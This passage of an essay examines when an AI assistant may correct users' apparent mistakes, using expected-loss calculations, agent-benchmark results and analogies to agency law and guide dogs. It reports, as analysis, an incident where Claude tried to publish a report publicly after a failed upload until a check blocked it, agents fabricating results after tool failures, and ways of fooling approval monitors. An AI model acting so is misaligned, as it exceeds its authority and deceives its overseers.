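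k/(1 + (k − 1)r) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions. If they had erred independently, the expected number would have been less than one. "Wrong" meant disagreeing with most of 100 people, so some of those questions may be ambiguous.

However, *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a small case study, reports that models from OpenAI, Google and xAI missed different planted defects in a set of instructions, and together found them all. Hossain and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.07) between leading models and small open ones. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so they would raise many false alarms as second judges.

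*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how much models' errors overlap instead of assuming that a different model will make different errors. It also mentions a study of models that approve an agent's actions, in which every reliable way to fool them used a shared source of evidence. Shared evidence may be the harder problem for corrections. Two models with nothing in common would both move the tablet reminder to the morning if neither had seen the prescription.

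### Limits the user sets beforehand

The user knows about her prescription, so she could tell the assistant never to change anything about medicine, or to ask before spending more than $50 on a correction. The Model Spec's agreed scope of autonomy is a version of this, and Waghmare and Sufi allow budgets for actions that someone can compensate for. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), software hides from the agent any tool that sends, deletes or pays, so the agent can't choose it until the required authorization is on record.

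This is the only arrangement here that can supply private facts the assistant lacks, so it does the most to reduce shared error. It also weakens the bias objection if software outside the assistant enforces the limit. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that hostile text in an email or on a web page can override a limit written only into the prompt.

But the user has to foresee the problem. The woman with the sleeping tablet would need to anticipate that her assistant might alter reminders, and a rule she set in January may not fit a prescription she gets in June. Some limits also need interpreting. A program can check whether a purchase costs more than $50, but applying "leave my work documents alone" requires someone to decide whether a shopping list for the office party is a work document.

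A budget measures only money, so it can miss other kinds of harm, such as any caused by the $3 carton of cow's milk. Limits on single corrections also don't cap the total, since an assistant that may risk $50 at a time can risk $1,000 in 20 corrections. A monthly cap of $100 would limit the financial loss however badly the assistant estimates it.

### A track record

An employer gives a reliable clerk more freedom over time, and a developer could do the same with an assistant. The difficulty is how long a record has to be. If the true error rate is ε, the probability of n corrections in a row without an error is (1 − ε)ⁿ, provided the errors are independent. The highest rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

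(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε ≈ 3/n

Correcting has a lower expected loss than asking only when the error rate is below c/A. With a question at c = 1, the required record grows with the loss from a wrong correction:

| Loss from a wrong correction (A) | Error rate at which correcting matches asking | Error-free corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the lunch) | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 10% | 29 |
| 100 | 1% | 299 |
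| 1,000 (the rent) | 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single error raises the number of cases needed for the rent to about 4,700. A user who pays rent monthly would need 250 years to supply even 3,000 cases, so only a company that combines many users' records could collect enough.

The assistant can build this record without correcting anyone. It notes what it would have done, asks the user, and compares the answer with its guess. But if users give a wrong answer 1% of the time, 3,000 questions produce about 30 disagreements even when the assistant is always right. That is ten times the number of real errors the developer is trying to detect. And users who approve everything without reading give any assistant a perfect record.

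An assistant's record on lunches and reminders can't show how reliably it corrects payments. Suppose it makes 9,900 small corrections without an error and gets 10 of 100 payments wrong. Its overall record is 99.9%, but on payments it is 90%. The two kinds of correction depend on different facts, and knowing a friend's habits doesn't help the assistant identify a landlord's bank. People also probably check an account number more carefully than a lunch date, so an unusual account number is more likely to be deliberate. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, so its record should start again.

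Unnoticed errors make the record look better than it is. If users notice a fraction d of wrong corrections, a record of n corrections with no reported errors only supports an upper bound of 3/(nd) on the error rate. When they notice one in four, the rent example needs about 12,000 corrections instead of 3,000. The agent's own log may not help, because an invented success would appear there as a success. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tests agents whose tools have failed and distinguishes those that report the failure honestly from those that invent a result. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian write that the annoyance of a question is immediate and visible, while harm from an unauthorized action often appears late and is blamed on something else. A company that monitors only complaints would therefore loosen the limits too soon.

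A record answers the regress objection because the evidence comes from outside the assistant. It also exposes bias if someone else keeps the record. It protects against shared error only to the extent that unusual cases have already come up.

### The rent transfer

Suppose a user types his landlord's account number with two digits apparently swapped. If a list classifies payments as irreversible, the assistant has to ask him about the number. But the list's author must also have considered payee records. If the list treats editing a saved account number as a harmless change to an address book, the assistant can "correct" the number without asking and then pay the rent as the list allows. A one-way rule keeps the assistant from arguing that one month's rent is a small sum, but it doesn't correct the list's classification of payee edits.

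Nothing the assistant saves beforehand will bring the money back. If the rent isn't due tonight, the assistant can schedule the payment for tomorrow and tell the user which account it chose, so he has a day to cancel.

*POLAR*'s method would give the transfer a score of zero if its author had marked payments as leaving the system for good. The checkpoint would check for the user's approval of the usual account and, on a strict reading, find none. A second model, asked whether he had made a typing error, would have the same record of years of payments to the usual account and would probably agree with the first.

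The user's own limits could backfire. "Pay only accounts I have used before" blocks the account number he typed and permits the one the assistant prefers, which is the wrong one if the landlord has changed banks. He would be safer with "never change an account number I have typed".

If the assistant had corrected 3,000 account numbers without an error, it could send the rent to the usual account without asking. But that record would not show how it handles unfamiliar changes, such as a bank's new format for account numbers.

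## What should the assistant do when it may not correct?

Under nearly all of these arrangements, the assistant ends up asking the user about his landlord's account number. If the assistant doesn't ask, or the user answers without reading the question, forbidding the correction does little good. The other obvious option is to do what the user said, which can be worse than a wrong correction.

### Do AI systems ask when they should?

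Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five facts that each task depended on. About a fifth of these gaps were contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern California schools that named schools in the south. The agents could put questions to a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question was about one of the gaps. These are the results for the database tasks, where "solved" means at least once in three tries:

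| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were about a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to ask. The drop in solved tasks exaggerates the problem, because an agent had to close every gap in a task to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each gap would find all four in a task only 14% of the time. But even the best model missed almost two in five gaps, and close to half of its questions were irrelevant.

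Many gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude had only the task description and no database tools, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had the tools. The drop was smallest for contradictions, some of which were visible in the text. An assistant can spot "Thursday the 13th" by reading the request, but it has to look at past payments before it can suspect that two digits are swapped.

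The restriction also requires assistants to ask more readily when more is at stake. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost no sign of this. They tested five combinations of model and agent software on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old files, and worded each task in 32 ways. Some wordings put the task in a contained test area, others in a shared or live system where nobody could undo a mistake. The agents acted in 65.5% of the contained cases and 64.0% of the dangerous ones.

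The agents did ask more often when a request didn't make clear which file or server the user meant. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent something definite to ask about, whereas danger alone doesn't. If they are right, suspected mistakes may prompt even fewer questions, because an account number with two digits swapped is still complete. The models were fairly small or older and ran with all confirmation steps switched off, so the results describe agents left entirely to their own judgment.

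Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks with unclear or missing information. The models asked the user something in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the four agent programs, and in 26.6% with the fourth. Ji and colleagues also found that one model asked three times as often in its maker's own software as in another program, perhaps because the maker's software had a built-in way to ask. A developer may therefore get an assistant to ask more questions without changing the model.

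Agents rarely asked about limits that nobody had mentioned. When Huang and colleagues left out a rule restricting what the agent could do, it finished the task about as often as before but followed the unstated rule in only 4.7% of runs. This resembles the case of the confidential folder, whose owner has said nothing about copies.

All of these tasks had something missing or unclear, and few involved a user who was simply wrong. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that case. In its customer-service tests, a simulated customer made a request and added a mistaken idea about how to solve the problem, for example that an upgrade to business class would fix everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score fell from 88.8 to 65.8 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 89.2 to 79.2. On average, the agent noted in its reasoning that something was wrong with the idea in 92.1%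 of runs. Yet across three Gemini models, the agent never mentioned this to the customer in 23% to 34% of those runs.

### How much does an answer help?

Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't reliably make it ask good ones. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models merely prompted to ask either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. In *LHAW* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%. The most common fault was packing several questions into one.

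*Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that a question is useful only if the user can answer it. The man paying his rent may not be able to answer "Is this account number valid?", but he can say whether his landlord has changed banks.

The timing of a question also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld a piece of information from agents and then supplied it at a fixed point in the task. In one set of tasks, agents that were never told what result the user wanted solved 40% of the tasks in at least one of three tries. Agents told a tenth of the way through solved 78%, almost as many as agents that knew from the start. Those told 30% of the way through solved 50%, and at 70% the information no longer helped. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through.

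The groups of tasks were small, so the percentages are uncertain, but the pattern fits the case of an assistant that has moved a lunch and then books a table and a train for the new day. In separate sessions where agents were free to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50% of the way through.

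Huang and colleagues estimated how much answering agents' questions would raise success by replacing each run in which an agent had asked with runs of the same agent on the task with full instructions. Success would have risen by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when a limit was missing, mostly because so few agents asked. Nobody answered the agents in the study, so the estimates assume that an agent that gets an answer does as well as one that had full instructions from the beginning.

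However, models can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model by rewarding it for asking about missing information and for not asking about anything else. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in a kind of work it hadn't been trained on.

### Saying yes by habit

Even a good question asked at the right time helps only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command. That figure alone is weak evidence that users don't read the requests, since most of the commands were probably safe.

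An experiment on the same page provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, let them work with the agent, and at one point replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. But neither fact easily explains why testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as the session went on.

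Hospitals have had this problem for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact badly with another, the ordering system shows a warning, which the doctor can override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at the university hospital in Leuven overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions over two years.

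Carelessness doesn't explain all of these overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, gives average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%, but reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides to be appropriate, which means many of the warnings weren't worth heeding. Such warnings may be how the habit starts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can turn overriding into a reflex, so that doctors also miss the warnings that matter.

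Doctors don't override every alert, though. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes may make certain painkillers risky. Doctors overrode 882 of the 2,361 warnings (37%). They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, which leaves about 4% for all other patients. They seem to have been weighing something they knew about the patient.

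Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. People may be overloaded by too many warnings and the effort of finding the useful ones, or they may stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. An assistant that overloads its user should ask fewer questions. If the cause is repetition, it might be enough to make a question about a bank account look different from one about lunch.

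Either way, a rule that makes an assistant ask too often weakens the protection it relies on. Suppose that in a month an assistant suspects 20 mistakes in payments and 180 in small matters like the lunch. Two of the 20 payments are in fact what the user meant, and a wrong correction there has a loss of 1,000. If the assistant asks only about payments, and she reads nine questions in ten and says yes to the rest, the expected loss from wrong corrections is

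2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 200

If the assistant asks about all 200 and she now reads only half, the loss rises to 1,000. The extra questions add 800 in misdirected payments and 180 for the nuisance of answering them. Correcting the small matters without asking would have had an expected loss of 0.1 each, or 18 in total.

The figures for her attention are invented, but the argument holds as long as her attention falls as the number of questions rises. This is a better reason than convenience for letting assistants correct small mistakes, because each question about a lunch makes her less likely to answer the question about the rent properly. It is also a reason not to read the restriction so strictly that the assistant must ask before fixing the spelling of a film title. OpenAI's warning about needless confirmations supports the same conclusion.

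The form of the question may matter as well. The Claude Code users who approved 97% of commands rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. Plans are rarer than commands and contain more to disagree with, so it's unclear from this comparison what made people read them. Still, an assistant can avoid questions where a thoughtless yes is dangerous, such as "Send to your usual account instead?" Showing both account numbers, with neither selected, is safer because a habitual click then sends nothing.

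### Mistakes that are dangerous to obey

The most serious objection to the restriction is that it is based only on the harm a wrong correction could do, not the harm of obeying a mistake. This isn't a problem when the assistant can ask the user what they meant. But when it can't ask, it has to either correct or comply, and the harm of obeying a mistake may matter more than the harm of a wrong correction.

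In the earlier project folder example, the backup is stale and the files may be confidential. The assistant is 60% sure that the owner is mistaken. Obeying a mistaken instruction would cause a loss of 5,000, and keeping an unwanted copy of confidential files would cause a loss of 500. If the owner is away, the expected loss is 200 from correcting and 3,000 from complying. The restriction still forbids the correction and allows the assistant to delete the only copy.

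The folder case isn't unusual. People would most want help with a wrong recipient, a wrong dose or the deletion of a last copy. A wrong correction can also do great damage in these cases, so the restriction removes the assistant's help where users need it most.

John Stuart Mill discusses an emergency of this kind in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge that others know is unsafe. He could be gravely harmed, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks an official or anyone else may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since "he does not desire to fall into the river".

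The assistant with the backup log seems to be in the official's position. But Mill adds that when harm is possible but not certain, only the man himself can judge whether the risk is worth taking, so others should warn him and leave the choice to him. (He makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think.) An assistant that is 60% or even 95% sure doesn't have the certainty Mill asks for. Mill also doesn't say what to do when the harm is uncertain *and* there is no time for a warning, which is the assistant's difficulty when the folder's owner is away.

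The official in Mill's example only turns the man back, which leaves time to explain that the bridge is unsafe. He doesn't march him across a different bridge on the grounds that he usually takes that one. The example is therefore a good argument for stopping the deletion, but a much weaker one for doing something else in its place.

### When nobody answers

The rent transfer illustrates this third fallback. The assistant is 95% sure that two digits are swapped, and the user is on a plane, so it can't ask him until he lands. Wrongly correcting and wrongly complying each have a loss of 1,000, so correcting has an expected loss of 50 and complying has one of 950. If holding the payment until he lands has a loss of 20, from a late fee and an annoyed landlord, and asking him then adds 1, holding is the best choice, with a total loss of 21.

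If the restriction let the assistant only ask or comply, the expected loss would rise from 50 to 950 whenever the user couldn't be reached. If the assistant can also hold, the expected loss is 20, and the restriction does better than free correction would. The rule therefore needs to include holding as a separate fallback.

Holding also doesn't depend on how sure the assistant ought to be:

| True probability of a mistake | Correct | Comply | Hold |
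|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 950 | 20 |
| 80% | 200 | 800 | 20 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 20 |

If the delay has a loss of *d* and the user can settle the matter later, holding beats the other two when

d < min((1 − p)A, pB)

The right side is the assistant's expected loss if it makes the better choice on its own. For the rent, holding is best if the true probability is between 2% and 98%. An assistant that holds loses nothing by being overconfident.

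The assistant still has to judge the delay, so the circularity problem remains. But the loss from a short delay is often easier to judge than what the user meant. A rental contract, for example, gives the due date and the late fee, and a developer can list such things in advance. The opposite risk is that the assistant holds too readily to avoid a hard decision. If it holds whenever it has a doubt, it will avoid sending money to the wrong account but leave many of its user's errands undone.

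The assistant has to tell the user that it is holding the payment, or the user will think the rent is paid. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a pause that suits this purpose. It blocks the next action without abandoning the task, identifies what is missing, and leads to a definite next step, which may be a question, a single limited check, or handing the matter to a person. It also leaves a record of why the agent stopped. For the rent, the notice might tell the user that the payment hasn't gone out, which digits differ from last month, and when the late fee falls due.

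In the meantime, the assistant can try to reach the user another way, or prepare both versions of the payment so that he can choose one with a single tap. It may also be able to check the typed account number, because some banks tell the payer whether the name he gives matches the account. If the number belongs to the landlord, the suspicion was wrong and the assistant can make the payment as typed.

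### When waiting is the harm

Sometimes delay causes the harm. Suppose a user has two hotel bookings, and free cancellation for both ends at six. At ten to six, she asks her assistant to cancel the one in Lyon but gives the reference number for the one in Lille. If the assistant asks which she means and she doesn't reply in time, holding off leaves her paying for a room she doesn't want, but complying or correcting the request may cancel the booking she meant to keep.

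Another user asks for a reminder to take an antibiotic at "8 pn" tonight. If the assistant asks what he meant, eight o'clock may pass before he replies. The assistant should correct the typo and set the reminder for 8 pm, which the restriction allows. A reminder at eight is very unlikely to be worse than none, and he can dismiss it if he meant something else.

In the most urgent cases, the assistant may be able to pass on both possibilities instead of choosing between them. Suppose a woman tells her assistant to send an ambulance to 14 Elm Street for someone with chest pains, but her phone's location is 41 Elm Street. The assistant should call at once and give the dispatcher both addresses, saying which one she gave. Waiting for her to confirm could be fatal, and the assistant shouldn't replace her address with its own guess, since the phone's location may be out of date or she may be calling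 for a neighbour.

Many payments don't offer such a way out. If the transfer is the deposit on a house and the sale falls through at five o'clock, the loss from the delay might be 200 instead of 20. At a true probability of 95%, correcting would then be better than holding by 150, but the restriction forbids it. This advantage shrinks as the assistant becomes less trustworthy, and at a true probability of 80% the two options are equal. A user who knows he will be out of reach on the day of a purchase can avoid the problem by telling the assistant beforehand what to do if a detail looks wrong.

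### Hired agents and guide dogs

People who act for others have faced the same choice for centuries. The third *Restatement of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, requires an agent (here a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal) to follow the principal's lawful instructions and to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts he knows the principal would want. An estate agent who learns that a flat has been mispriced can't change the price without the owner's permission, but he has to tell the owner about the mistake.

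The second *Restatement* (1958) lets an agent act without permission in an emergency. If something unforeseen happens that his instructions don't cover, and he can't reach the principal, he may do what he reasonably believes necessary to prevent a substantial loss. For example, a property manager who can't reach the owner at two in the morning can call a plumber. This rule is more permissive than the restriction because it takes into account the loss the agent can prevent as well as the harm he might do.

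However, the emergency rule fills gaps in instructions, and the rent transfer has none, because the user gave an account number and nothing he failed to foresee has happened since. So the rule gives some support to an assistant that shuts off a leaking water valve while its user is on a plane, but not much to one that pays a different account from the one he named. A human agent also knows that a court may later find his belief unreasonable and make him pay, whereas an assistant has no money to pay with.

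Guide dogs are a closer comparison. Trainers teach them to refuse the command "forward" if a car is coming or the platform ends, a skill known as intelligent disobedience. The handler feels the dog stop, works out why, and gives another command. The dog also steers her around signposts and other obstacles without waiting for an order, then returns to its course. So it makes small corrections that she can feel and reverse at once, but stops when a mistake could kill her. It does not choose a destination for her based on where she went the day before.

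Refusing a command leaves matters roughly as they were, so the person who gave it can repeat it, change it or do the thing herself. If the assistant does something else instead, it may use up the money or the only copy before she knows about it. Substituting also adds room for error, since the assistant could send a transfer to any of many wrong accounts. And even if she gave the wrong account number, she authorized that payment, whereas nobody authorized the substitute.

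An agent can overstep its limits without any ill intent. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which Claude tried to upload a report to a company drive. When the upload failed, Claude's next idea was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked this. Stopping after the failed upload would only have delayed the report by an hour.

The comparison with the dog has its limits. A handler notices immediately when her dog stops, but a user may not read her assistant's messages until the evening. Trainers also teach dogs to refuse in a few kinds of physical danger that the dogs can see or hear, while an assistant may have to judge less obvious risks, such as whether a backup is out of date.

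### The user who insists

Suppose the assistant has asked about the account number, and the user says that it is right. How far this should change the assistant's mind depends on whether he read the question. Assume that a user who really meant the new number always confirms it, and that one who mistyped it confirms it by accident one time in 100. The probability of a mistake was 95%, and after his answer it is

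(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 0.16

This probability is still high enough that the assistant should ask a second time, marking the digits that differ. If the user confirms again, and his errors are independent, the probability drops to about 0.2%. The expected loss from complying is then about 2, so the assistant should make the payment.

But a user who approves things by habit might confirm a mistyped number 80% of the time. His first yes lowers the probability of a mistake only from 95% to 94%, and a second habitual yes hardly lowers it further. So habitual approval also makes insistence harder to interpret, and the assistant needs to ask for something the user has to think about, such as the name of the landlord's new bank.

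Insistence means something different when the user disputes a fact. The folder's owner may respond to the assistant's warning by saying that the backup is fine. She could be thinking of another drive or just be wrong. The best response is to check the drive with her, which takes a minute and changes nothing on it.

If she has clearly understood the warning and still wants the files gone, the assistant has good reasons to obey her. By the test for telling mistakes from disagreements, this is now a disagreement. The files and the loss are hers, and she may know something she doesn't care to explain to the assistant. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support their users' control over their own lives, argues that an assistant can support a misinformed user's control by correcting her, even if that means contradicting what she has said. That is a reason to tell her about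 the log, but not to overrule her once she knows.

Some evidence suggests that people who insist often do so knowingly. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors who wanted to override a warning had to get a password from a pharmacist, who explained the danger. Doctors still overrode 65.3% of the warnings. They had heard the reasons and decided that the patient needed both drugs, though the figure doesn't measure how often they were right.

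The case for declining is strongest when someone else would bear the loss. If the folder also holds the only copy of a colleague's work, the owner can't accept that risk for the colleague. An assistant may also have reason to doubt that the person insisting is the user, for instance if the request to pay a new account came in an email that told the user to ignore any warnings. Mill's exception for people too absorbed to think might cover a user who has confirmed 50 things in ten minutes, but that justifies asking again tomorrow, not refusing permanently.

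Many agents currently have the opposite weakness. Wu and colleagues also tested customers who kept repeating their mistaken idea until the agent explained why it wouldn't help. With these customers, three Gemini models lost 52% to 53% of their normal score on the airline tasks. They lost only 16% to 29% when instructed to expect insistence and defend their reasoning. But the simulated customer was wrong every time, so the test rewarded standing firm and can't show how often an agent with these instructions would resist a customer who was right.

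If the assistant declines, it should say so plainly and leave the user free to act without it. The owner of the folder can delete the files herself in a few seconds, so a refusal is little more than a last warning. A refusal matters much more to a blind user who pays all his bills by voice and has no other easy way to reach his bank. If the assistant won't pay the account he has confirmed twice, his rent could go unpaid. The assistant could suggest sending one dollar first and asking the landlord whether it has arrived. If the user declines and wants the full amount sent, the assistant should send it.
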